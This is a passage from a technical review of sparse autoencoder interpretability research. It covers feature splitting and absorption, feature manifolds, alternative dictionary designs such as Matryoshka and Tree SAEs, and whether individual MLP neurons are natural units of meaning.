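Independent features that are usually absent also pass, because switching one off doesn't restrict the other's values. Correlated features can pass too, as long as each is sometimes strong while the other is absent. Mutually exclusive categories such as "mammal" and "fish" are stable if their directions are at right angles and some inputs belong to no category. If about half of the inputs belong to none, the categories are stable at any angle. Strict hierarchies fail. Splitting and absorption both fix this by turning the hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories.

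Dorrell checked the condition on a GPT-2 dictionary and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of its more active latents. Violations appeared when the same dictionary processed French, German or computer code. For example, one latent responds to foreign words in English text, but on French Wikipedia it fires so widely that it fires whenever a latent for words like "as" does. The main result rules out strict hierarchies among the latents Dorrell tested, but not near-hierarchies, because a single token on which the narrow latent fires without the broad one can be enough for a pair to pass.

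Sun and colleagues (2025) found a different kind of split in Gemma 2 dictionaries, where some frequently active latents come in pairs with opposite decoder directions. Dorrell shows with a similar analysis that, when activations can't be negative, such a pair is the optimal way to encode a single quantity that is usually present. One latent handles values above the offset and the other handles values below it. The pairs disappeared when Sun and colleagues kept the same model but used an autoencoder design that allows negative activations, so the split came from the autoencoder.

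These results limit what splitting can tell us about a network. One network might represent each labrador as "dog" plus "labrador" and each poodle as "dog" plus "poodle", while another has a single direction for each breed, with any two breeds 60 degrees apart. If the lengths match, both networks have the same activation vectors for these breeds, so an autoencoder would learn the same latents for both. The networks can differ only in how later layers use the vectors, such as whether a later computation responds to the shared "dog" direction alone. Separate latents for labradors and poodles are therefore not evidence that the network lacks a general concept of dogs or that it treats each breed as a unit.

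We learn more when a dictionary keeps a latent that the loss tends to remove. The broad latents that Peng and colleagues traced through larger and larger dictionaries may be an example, but their limit on active latents may have been too loose to put much pressure on the broad ones.

### Features without natural pieces

The example defined colours and shapes as separate pieces, but some features may have no such pieces. One candidate is the circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues (2024) reported in some language models. Seven points on the circle have names, but nothing in the circle's geometry divides it into seven parts. A dictionary could cover the circle's plane with four latents, in two opposite pairs, or place seven, twenty or a hundred latents around the edge.

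Researchers call a feature of this kind a feature manifold: a curve, surface or higher-dimensional shape on which position carries meaning. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask whether manifolds could use up most of a dictionary. They assume that each feature has its own subspace, at right angles to all the others, and that each latent serves only one feature. Training then amounts to dividing N latents among the features so as to minimise

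p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

Here pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents it receives, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains on that feature.

A feature that is either present or absent needs only one latent. If all features were like this, the best dictionary of N latents would have one for each of the N most common features. This agrees with the link between frequency and dictionary size that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet.

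Each extra latent on a manifold may lower the loss a little more. Michaud and colleagues model this with two exponents. The frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), so a larger α means that frequency falls faster with rank. The loss on a manifold with n latents is proportional to n^−β, so a small β means that extra latents keep lowering the loss even when the manifold already has many. If α is smaller than β, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the total number of latents, N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, ten times as many latents would represent only about five times as many features.

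The effect can be much larger when even one common feature is a manifold. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with α = 0.5 in which only the most common feature was a manifold. When β was far below α, the best allocation of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features, with the other 97 million latents dividing the manifold ever more finely.

Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of real manifolds. When Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders on points around a circle, the loss kept falling as dozens of latents covered shorter and shorter arcs. On hollow spheres in higher dimensions, the autoencoders could use at least 10,000 latents, and for spheres of six to eight dimensions β was only about 0.05. But these points were all the same distance from the centre. When the distance varied, as it would if a feature could be weak or strong, the loss levelled off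 at about two latents per dimension. This is probably because a flat boundary can cut off a short arc of a circle, but misses the weak points in that direction when strength varies.

Michaud and colleagues call this the strongest argument against the worrying scenario, and note that Engels and colleagues saw such variation in real models. Gemma Scope dictionaries also show little sign of that scenario. Latents packed along a manifold should have near-identical neighbours, but few latents in these dictionaries do. In one dictionary, the latents with an extremely similar neighbour were paired with dead latents.

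Estimates of α are less reliable. Michaud and colleagues suggest about 0.5 to 0.7, based on how quickly firing rates fall from the most to the least active latents in Gemma Scope. But the slopes they measured, 0.57 and 0.74, should equal 1 + α by their formula, which would make α negative. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case applies to real dictionaries.

Even if manifolds take up few latents, there is no canonical way to divide them into pieces, as with the earlier example of years along a curve. A larger dictionary that adds latents along the weekday circle would split features without finding new concepts.

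### Tests with known features

Sometimes division does stop. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, trained small networks with 64 hidden neurons on three parity tasks, each of which asks whether a set of four bits contains an odd number of ones. They then trained dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents on these networks. Instead of counting latents directly, they calculated an effective number of features,

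F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is latent i's share of the total activation. Ten latents with equal shares count as ten, and a latent that hardly ever fires adds very little.

With a penalty strength of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01 it kept rising at every size tested, and at 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether. Bereska and colleagues conclude that with enough regularisation they are measuring the network's structure and not an arbitrary subdivision. But a plateau is weak evidence that the dictionary has found the right number of features, because Dorrell's threshold of λ/2 predicts that a stronger penalty will make any dictionary stop dividing sooner, whatever features the network has. Bereska and colleagues also advise comparing counts only between networks analysed with the same settings.

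This result is consistent with the examples above, in which the penalty causes splitting, because a stronger penalty has two effects. It makes compounds more worthwhile, since they reduce the penalty by more, but it also makes small differences between inputs less worth encoding. Which effect matters more depends on the data.

*HiPACE* calculates where the balance lies for one kind of hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues consider a parent concept, such as fruit, with several children that can occur together, such as apple, banana and pear. Each child's direction is the parent direction plus a separate part of length s, at right angles to everything else. When k children are present, the activation vector is

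x = k × parent + s(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ)

where each r is the direction specific to one child. The loss in this model uses L0 instead of L1. With a latent for each child, the reconstruction is perfect and the cost is λk. With only a parent latent, the penalty is λ but the squared error is s²k. The parent latent alone is therefore cheaper when

λ > s²k/(k − 1)

With s = 0.5, the boundary is at 0.5 for two children and 0.375 for three, and it approaches 0.25 as k grows. There is no boundary with one child, because the child latent adds a penalty of λ, while the parent latent adds the same penalty plus an error. A labrador is only one breed, so a child latent always gives a lower loss for it, but a shared latent can give a lower loss for a text about several fruits. Zhang and colleagues call this switch to a single parent latent "absorption", which differs from the process that Chanin and colleagues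 describe.

In simulated data, the predicted boundary was within 15 percent of the observed one in all 30 settings. This mostly checks the arithmetic, because the simulation compared the same two quantities used to derive the formula. Trained TopK autoencoders are a better test, and 12 of 16 switched within one step of the predicted limit on active latents. The other four, which had the largest families, kept a parent latent alongside the child latents.

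The evidence from a language model is less direct. Zhang and colleagues used families of nouns from WordNet, a database of relations between English words, to test whether a lower predicted boundary correlated with decoder directions closer to the parent than to the children in Pythia 160M. Their preregistered measure gave a correlation of the wrong sign. They traced the problem to family size and developed a new measure, which gave correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers on held-out families. The second result supports a link between word hierarchies and dictionary structure, but it is weak evidence for the exact formula because it comes from one small model and a revised measure.

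These calculations all assume that training finds the best dictionary, or at least a good one. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested this assumption with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. The average number of features per input went up to about eight. In some settings, half of the features were children that occurred only when their parents did. In a simple case with one parent and one child, the best dictionary provably has one latent for the parent and one for the combined direction, as in the labrador example. Plascencia looked for the point at which trained autoencoders would switch from recovering the true features to merging them in this way.

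In 200 training runs across ten settings, no dictionary recovered all 256 features and no latent met the criterion for a merger. Another 3,300 runs with a faster training method, covering the full range of penalties, dictionary sizes and proportions of nested pairs, gave the same result. Reconstruction was nearly perfect in the main runs, but the typical true feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.47 to 0.73 with its closest latent. Doubling the length of training in one setting made almost no difference.

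This result is a reason not to assume that real dictionaries have the structure of optimal ones. But it comes from autoencoders that were hardly sparse. Between 23 and 48 percent of their latents were active on each input, at least ten times the proportion of true features that were active, and Plascencia tried no penalty above 0.01. All the runs also used the basic ReLU design and the same set of true directions. In real dictionaries, where far fewer latents are active, Chanin and colleagues did find the absorption that theory predicts.

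### When recovery is guaranteed

Under some conditions, the true features do minimise the loss. In the simplest case, no two features ever occur together. If the offset is also zero, every input with a given feature lies on the same ray, however strong the feature is. With a weak penalty, the offset is zero if more than half of the inputs contain no feature. The limit of one latent per ray then gives one latent per feature, so a larger dictionary does not divide the features further.

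Published theorems relax this condition in different ways. As Dorrell summarises them, Cui and colleagues (2026) prove recovery when features are extremely sparse and their directions are all at least 90 degrees apart. An n-dimensional space has room for at most 2n such directions, so the theorem could cover at most 1,536 features in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions. Tang and colleagues (2025) study an approximation to the loss that is accurate when features are rare enough, and show that only the true features minimise this approximation.

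Dorrell's own result requires less but also guarantees less. Suppose that each feature sometimes occurs alone, that some inputs contain no features, and that the directions are at right angles. A dictionary with one latent per feature then satisfies the convex-hull condition if, for every feature, the following sum over all the other features is at most 1:

Σ (average activation of feature j) / (activation of feature j when it occurs alone)

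If each feature has the same strength whenever it is present, this sum is the average number of other features per input. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so denser data may also pass. Passing shows only that certain small changes to the dictionary would not lower the loss. A larger dictionary could still reach a lower loss by using compounds.

Language probably falls outside these guarantees. The larger GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues studied have more than 40 active latents per token, which suggests that many features are usually present at once, even if latents and features don't match exactly. Concepts in a hierarchy also violate the requirement that each feature sometimes occurs alone, since every labrador is a dog.

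## Dictionaries trained to keep broad and narrow concepts together

If the training loss makes dictionaries divide concepts, a different loss should produce different latents from the same network. Researchers have tried several alternatives, mostly to get more useful dictionaries, but these attempts also test that prediction. When the network and the data stay the same, any change in the latents comes from the method.

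### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and trains several dictionaries at once. The smallest dictionary contains only the earliest latents, each larger one adds more, and the largest contains them all. Each must rebuild the activation vector without help from the latents outside it. The reconstruction from the first m latents is

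x̂(m) = c + z₁D₁ + … + zₘDₘ

and the loss adds up the errors for every chosen size:

L = ‖x − x̂(m₁)‖² + ‖x − x̂(m₂)‖² + … + a sparsity term

The labrador example shows why this protects broad latents. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the dog latent but not the labrador latent, and the L1 penalty applies only to the full dictionary. If the dog latent stops firing on labradors, L1 falls from 2 to √2, which lowers the loss by about 0.06 per labrador when λ is 0.1. But the smallest dictionary then has no latent active on labradors, so its squared error rises from 1 to 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss and removes only 0.06, so training favours a dog latent that fires on every dog.

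Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues tested this design in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. In a four-layer model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents included one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the closest latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 had separate latents for Lily and Sue but also had a general latent covering both.

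Their larger test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The main comparison was with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents but lets it vary between tokens. With an average of 40 active latents per token, the results were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
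| Latents needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Both designs were trained on the same data in the same order, so most of the absorption in the BatchTopK dictionary must come from its training loss. The Matryoshka dictionaries also did better than BatchTopK at every sparsity level on 35 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or sentiment from a single latent. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, other designs often got worse on these benchmarks, but Matryoshka dictionaries improved or stayed level, so larger dictionaries don't inevitably lose broad concepts.

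Training with five nested dictionaries took about 50 percent longer. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) used three, and each training step took about 25 percent longer. Peter and Søgaard also got dictionaries of several sizes with less compute by training one ordinary dictionary, ranking its latents by average squared activation and dropping the weakest. These pruned dictionaries had more interpretable latents than the Matryoshka dictionaries but reconstructed activations less well. The Matryoshka dictionaries also reconstructed activations better than separately trained ordinary dictionaries, whereas Bussmann and colleagues found the opposite. The results may differ because the two studies used different layers and Peter and Søgaard trained on a tenth as much text.

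### Absorption traded for hedging

The inner dictionaries in the nested design are prone to hedging because they are small. In hedging, a latent picks up part of a correlated concept that has no latent of its own.

Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two cancel. They gave the inner dictionary's loss an adjustable weight, β, and simulated one parent feature with three children. At β = 0, which gives an ordinary autoencoder, the parent latent showed absorption. When only the inner dictionary's loss shaped the parent latent, it showed hedging. At β = 0.25 the two effects roughly cancelled, and the autoencoder recovered the features almost perfectly.

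On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues weighted each nested dictionary's error at a fixed fraction of the weight given to the next larger dictionary's error, and trained ten dictionaries for each fraction. A fraction of about 0.75 did better than either an ordinary autoencoder or a standard Matryoshka one on probing, splitting and a test of how well latents isolate single concepts. Higher fractions did better on a similar test, which removes a misleading association from a classifier, and they could not fully explain why. They also showed that a single weight cannot always balance the two faults for every feature.

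In the simulation, they could tell that a weight of 0.25 was right because they knew the features. For a real network, researchers choose the weight using benchmark scores, and each weight gives the broad latents slightly different boundaries. Bussmann and colleagues also found more absorption with three nested dictionaries than with five. Using ten reduced absorption slightly further, but the latents were harder to interpret and the reconstructions did more damage to the model's predictions.

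### Choosing the shortest description

Another approach leaves training alone and changes how researchers choose between dictionaries. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a network's activations to a friend as a list of active latents and their strengths. The best dictionary is the one that needs the fewest bits for a given reconstruction error, a rule known as minimum description length. A rough upper limit on the bits per token is

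L0 × (B + log₂ m)

Each active latent takes B bits to record its strength and log₂ m bits to identify which of the m latents it is. For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active and 7 bits of precision, this gives 1,405 bits. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits. The most extreme splitting would give the dictionary one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for this dictionary, although their formula gives about 2,006. Both figures are higher than the ordinary dictionary's 1,405 bits, even though the extreme dictionary would score better on sparsity.

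Under the same formula, doubling the 25,000-latent dictionary adds one bit to the description for each active latent, so the description gets shorter only if at least three fewer latents are active at the same error.

Their simplest case of splitting has two features, A and B, each either present or absent. One dictionary has a latent for each. Another has three latents that never fire together, for A alone, B alone, and both. The three-latent dictionary is always sparser, because one latent replaces two whenever A and B occur together. In bits, however, each latent costs the entropy of its on-off pattern,

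H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is how often it fires. If A and B are each present on 10 percent of inputs, the costs are:

| Inputs with both A and B | Bits with two latents | Bits with three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 2.5% | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| 8% | 0.938 | 0.685 |

Splitting scores better on the criterion once A and B occur together about two and a half times as often as they would by chance. Only the data differ between the three rows. A network could represent A and B separately in all of them, and the compound latent would still score better when the features are strongly correlated.

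The preference also depends on encoding each latent separately. Both dictionaries convey exactly which of A and B is present, so a code that used the relationships between latents would need the same number of bits for either. Ayonrinde and colleagues defend separate encoding by arguing that people need to understand latents one at a time.

Minimising description length can favour keeping the broad concept in a hierarchy, but only if the dictionary lets one latent depend on another. For example, an encoding that records whether a bird is present only when it has already recorded an animal takes fewer bits than one with separate latents for "bird" and "other animal". Maximising sparsity never favours keeping the broad concept in this case.

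In one experiment, the criterion did select a dictionary size. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of different widths on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and compared those with the same error. The widest had latents that looked like whole digits, and the narrowest had latents that looked like small fragments or points. A dictionary in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes, gave the shortest description. But that dictionary is the best only for the chosen level of error, and finding it means training many autoencoders. Ayonrinde and colleagues did not run this selection on a language model. For GPT-2, they compared one existing dictionary with two extremes.

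### Judging latents by the network's output

Reconstruction error counts every difference between activation vectors, including those that don't affect the network's output. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) instead trained autoencoders to preserve the network's predictions. They replaced the activation vector with the autoencoder's output, ran the remaining layers, and penalised any change in the next-token probabilities. They kept the L1 penalty and left the network's weights fixed.

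A dictionary trained this way might reach the right prediction by a route that the network doesn't normally use. To discourage this, they also tested a variant that penalises changes in the activations of later layers. They trained all three kinds on layer 6 of GPT-2 small, starting with 46,080 latents, and compared dictionaries that did similar damage to the model's predictions:

| Training target | Active latents per token | Live latents | Increase in prediction loss |
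|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary dictionary had 11,000 more live latents than the variant and still harmed predictions slightly more. Its latents were also more tightly clustered. The average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 0.166 higher than in the output-trained dictionary and 0.04 higher than in the variant. Split latents tend to have similar directions, so many of the fine distinctions in an ordinary dictionary probably have little effect on what the network predicts. These improvements required 2 to 3.5 times as much training time.

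But training on the output alone does not determine a unique dictionary. When Braun and colleagues trained dictionaries this way, different random seeds gave quite different latents. Including the later layers in the loss made the latents similar across seeds and greatly reduced the distortion of those layers' activations.

End-to-end training also leaves the incentive for compounds in place. If a dictionary can reproduce a blue square exactly, the network's prediction is the same whether the dictionary uses one latent or two, so the sparsity penalty still favors using one. The method can drop distinctions that don't affect the network's output, but it has no particular way to distinguish a compound from its components.

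### Built-in parents and penalised compounds

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Latents below the top level can have an assigned parent, and a child can fire only when its parent does. The loss, which is similar to the Matryoshka one, requires each level to reconstruct the activations using only its own latents and those in the levels above it.

They argue that researchers have been identifying parents too loosely. The usual test is activation coverage, the share of a child's active tokens on which the parent also fires. By this test, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" counted as a perfect parent of a latent that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent also fired on those words, though only weakly. Another latent fired on 20 percent of all tokens with no clear meaning, so it covered many unrelated latents.

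Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to recognise the tokens on which the child fires, take the probe's direction d*, and calculate

score = the smaller of d*·D(child) and d*·D(parent)

where D is a latent's decoder direction. The score is high only if both latents help to build the child's concept. The time latent scored well with a latent for "Monday" and badly with the one for political parties.

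The experiments compared several designs on GPT-2 small, with about 24,600 latents each. Tree dictionaries had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka ones and reconstructed the activations better. A much larger share of the tree dictionaries' parent-child pairs met both conditions. Some of that advantage is automatic, because the tree design guarantees that parents cover their children. The reconstruction condition is more informative, since the design only encourages it and some built-in pairs fail it. Tree dictionaries also had more dead latents than the other designs.

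A latent's place in the tree partly reflects the training procedure. Every few thousand steps, an algorithm moves dead children to parents that have accumulated a lot of reconstruction error. A parent that activates often therefore tends to receive more children, whether or not the network divides that concept more finely.

Levinson's decomposability penalty has a different aim. It adds a term for each latent i in the main dictionary,

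pᵢ = exp(−‖Dᵢ − D̂ᵢ‖²/σ²)

where D̂ᵢ is the meta-SAE's attempt to rebuild the latent's decoder direction and σ sets how close a match must be to count. The term is near 1 when the attempt succeeds and near 0 when it fails. With the settings Levinson chose for GPT-2 large, the penalty raised the reconstruction error by 9.3 percent.

Levinson treats the results for Gemma 2 9B as preliminary. In that model, an ordinary latent for "cookies" covered both the food and the files that websites store. With the penalty, one latent covered the food and two covered the files. The penalty does not reward the dictionary for also keeping a latent for the word in general. Matryoshka training and the penalty both address shared structure between latents, but they can favour different levels of detail. Matryoshka training protects broad concepts, while Levinson's examples show broad latents dividing by meaning.

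### Comparisons where the features are known

The artificial data in *SynthSAEBench* allow a more direct comparison. The benchmark's standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and 10,880 of those features belong to 128 trees. The dictionaries have only 4,096 latents, because real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than the network has features. The benchmark treats each latent as a detector for the true feature closest to it.

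Matryoshka dictionaries did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88, though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Linear probes trained on the true labels reached 0.974, so the activations contained more information than any dictionary recovered. These data satisfy the linear representation hypothesis by design, so a dictionary's failure on a real network doesn't necessarily mean that the network lacks linear features.

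The benchmark also shows that success on simpler data may not carry over. Matching pursuit autoencoders choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), this method recovered an artificial hierarchy exactly, while standard designs showed absorption. In *SynthSAEBench*, it had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. As the feature directions overlapped more, it reconstructed the data better but recovered the features less well, which suggests that it was using the overlap to improve reconstruction. On GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues found that matching pursuit had more absorption than TopK.

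Game-playing networks are a middle ground, because the network is real and researchers can list the features of the board. Bussmann and colleagues tested Matryoshka dictionaries on models trained on chess and Othello and found no clear advantage over other designs. With more than about 150 active latents, the Matryoshka dictionaries did slightly worse. This shows that the gains on Gemma are not universal, but it is weak evidence about language, because these models are small and the positions of pieces may not form much of a hierarchy.

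### Recovered or imposed levels

The strongest claim for these methods is that they recover a hierarchy the network already has. The evidence for this is better for individual broad latents than for the levels of the hierarchy. In the first-letter test, a probe and an ablation had already indicated that Gemma uses a shared direction for words starting with S, including "short". Matryoshka latents for such concepts miss far fewer examples, so they agree better with the probe and ablation results, which don't depend on the dictionary.

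Researchers choose the levels, however. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues gave their smallest dictionary 2,048 latents, while Chanin and colleagues gave their three smallest 128, 512 and 2,048. The thousandth latent is therefore on the top level of the first hierarchy and the third level of the second. Cao and colleagues used multiples of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the sizes at random throughout training, and most scores hardly changed. The benefit evidently doesn't depend on finding the right boundaries, so it is hard to treat those boundaries as a fact about the network.

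The order of the latents is also an imperfect guide to how general they are. A latent belongs in the smallest dictionary if it greatly reduces reconstruction error, and common concepts usually reduce it more than rare ones. A narrow but common concept could therefore come before a broad but rare one.

A Tree SAE also assumes that each narrow latent has only one broad parent, so it would have to place "blue square" under either "blue" or "square". Bussmann and colleagues traced latents through ordinary dictionaries of increasing size and found that some narrow latents had several broad parents. They kept only the closest parent so that they could draw a tree.

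To test whether a hierarchy comes from the network or from the way the dictionary was trained, researchers could train dictionaries on the same network with different level sizes, level weights and seeds, then count which parent-child pairs reappear. Pairs that depend on a particular setting are poor evidence of structure in the network. Researchers could also apply the methods to artificial data without any hierarchy, or to a network with random weights. If a method finds just as many convincing pairs there, the pairs it finds in a trained network are not evidence that the network learned a hierarchy.

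Even a pair that passes these tests may only describe the activations well. Only an intervention can show whether later layers respond to "dog" as a unit. Researchers could remove the dog direction when the text is about a labrador, then check whether the network can no longer use information about dogs in general but can still use information specific to labradors. If the same edit works for poodles, and for breeds that have no latent of their own, that would be good evidence that the network uses the broad concept. The concept-isolation test in the Matryoshka studies also removes latents, but it measures the effect on classifiers that the researchers trained, not on the network's later layers.

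## Whether the network's own neurons fix the level of detail

Neurons are an obvious candidate for canonical units because a network has a fixed set of them, so nobody has to choose a dictionary size. Researchers gave up on them mainly because so many seemed to serve several unrelated functions. In late 2026, several researchers argued that this judgement was wrong.

### What a neuron adds

In a transformer, "neuron" usually means a hidden unit of an MLP block, the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. (The other part, attention, moves information between tokens.) Each neuron reads the residual stream, computes its activation a, and adds a times a fixed vector w to the stream. Apart from a constant in some models, the block's output is

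a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction has the same form but is only approximate, whereas this sum is exact.

Neurons are also a less arbitrary set of axes than most. Rotating them, as in the earlier two-neuron example, would change what the network computes, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron's value separately. But someone could rotate the residual stream and keep the network's behavior the same by adjusting the surrounding weights. Researchers use the term "privileged basis" for axes that the architecture singles out.

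Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether this matters in practice. They looked for circuits, small sets of units that account for a behaviour, in Llama 3.1 8B. They studied how the model chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "the parents". They set every unit outside the circuit to its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the blocks' outputs, which are not a privileged basis. With a better method for estimating each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the behaviour. That is roughly as few units as with sparse autoencoder latents, so sparsity is no reason to prefer latents on this task.

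The stronger reason for not using neurons as the unit was that they are hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". On their interpretability scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron in the one-layer transformer scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Latents scored much higher. Templeton and colleagues later used automated ratings to compare neurons and latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, and latents again did better. A 2023 OpenAI project classed only about 1.7 percent of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

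### The classic examples reread

Cammarata argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence against neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, started the OpenAI project and helped find some of the examples that first persuaded the field.

In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model in which a car feature seemed to be spread across a group of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in that combination of neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that nothing reads the combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the structure they thought they had found. This matters because superposition helps a network only if the network can recover the features it has combined.

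Researchers also relied heavily on InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames flaws in its architecture for making the later layers overflow, and weak tools for making the result look worse. Ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, made 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If the network had mixed concepts because it had too few neurons, changes that didn't make it larger should not have helped so much.

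Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends its original job to related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call these jobs unrelated. Recursive generalization plausibly explains how the neuron came to respond to both "iy" and "do it yourself", but a shared history doesn't make them one concept. A long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things, so the account needs a rule for when an extension has become a separate job.

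In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about neurons for different reasons. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in MLP neurons. The argument is that overlap everywhere would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably use more resources than the overlap saved. Linsefors also cites a weight-decomposition method that found fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than neurons. If this is right, dictionaries could still be necessary for the residual stream, where researchers have trained most of them.

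### One car neuron or many

The most direct evidence on granularity comes from versions of the improved InceptionV1 that Cammarata trained across a 300-fold range of size. The neurons in small networks covered broader concepts. One car neuron covered many kinds of car, where larger networks had many neurons for specific cars. If networks made up for a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated concepts together, the small ones should instead have had neurons that responded to both cars and, say, cat faces. The networks were broadly legible at every size. According to a summary by Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, Cammarata also restricted layers to very few neurons, and those seemed to stay interpretable too.

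This looks very much like feature splitting because a sparse autoencoder is itself a small network, with its latents as hidden neurons. When either kind of network has more units, training can use them to draw finer distinctions. But an autoencoder's latents are meant to describe a different network. Claude 3 Sonnet stayed the same while the number of San Francisco latents rose from one to eleven, so at least some of those latents need not match anything the model computes with. A small image network, by contrast, passes a single car signal to its next layer where a larger one passes many.

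The network's width, the number of neurons in each layer, therefore sets the level of detail, instead of the dictionary's size. People choose the width too, usually based on cost and performance. But changing it produces a different network, so it isn't paradoxical that the list of concepts changes. Each image classifier can have a definite number of car neurons even if there is no correct number of car concepts for image classifiers in general.

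However, counting car neurons does not show how finely a network represents cars. The small network might tell a taxi from a van by combining its car neuron with others for colour and shape. The large one would have a general concept of cars if some later neuron responded equally to all the specific car neurons, but not if each of them affected only the score for its own kind of car. Finding out which is the case requires tracing connections between layers, much as deciding whether a language model has a general concept of dogs requires an intervention.

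Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and whether a neuron is legible is a matter of judgement. The network in the experiment, InceptionV1, also learns from images with fixed labels, including several types of car, so its training favours certain distinctions. A language model has no such list of labels to influence how its neurons divide up concepts.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence from language as well as images in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They ran the same inputs through pairs of independently trained models of similar size and looked for "Rosetta Neurons", pairs of neurons that are each other's best match by the correlation of their activations. Their language models had between about 40,000 and 2 million neurons. The number of matches grew in proportion to N^α, where N is the number of neurons and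 α was between about 0.5 and 0.7, so a model with ten times as many neurons has only about three to five times as many matches. Untrained networks had very few matches and no such trend.

The shared neurons became more selective in larger models and shifted towards specialised domains such as code and mathematics, which fits the change from one car neuron to many. But the other neurons, a growing share of the total, remained less selective. Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which a network always has more features than neurons. In this model, each of the most important features has a neuron that represents almost only that feature, and the rest stay mixed in ways that differ between networks.

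That account is hard to reconcile with Cammarata's view that almost all neurons are clean, although a neuron can serve one function and still respond to a wide range of inputs. The account also limits how canonical neurons can be. Retraining a dictionary on a fixed network changes the dictionary's latents and leaves the neurons the same, but retraining the network itself changes the neurons. In larger models, a larger share of neurons have no close match in another network. Factors other than width must therefore also affect which concepts get their own neurons.

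### Counting a neuron's jobs

Cammarata's main figure for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which separately counted each neuron's positive and negative activations, called its poles. About 90 percent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, another 7 percent had two related jobs, and roughly 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Neurons in many recent models can have negative activations, which make them add the opposite of their vector to the residual stream. Counting poles separately makes neurons look cleaner, because a neuron with one job when positive and another when negative counts as two clean units.

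Cammarata warns that the percentage depends on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic fires strongly only on text about the Titanic, but it can fire weakly on text about other voyages, or about steam engines and other technology of the period. An automated tool that used only the preceding text wrongly listed several unrelated functions for this neuron, which was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata estimates from small samples restricted to strong activations that about 97 percent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

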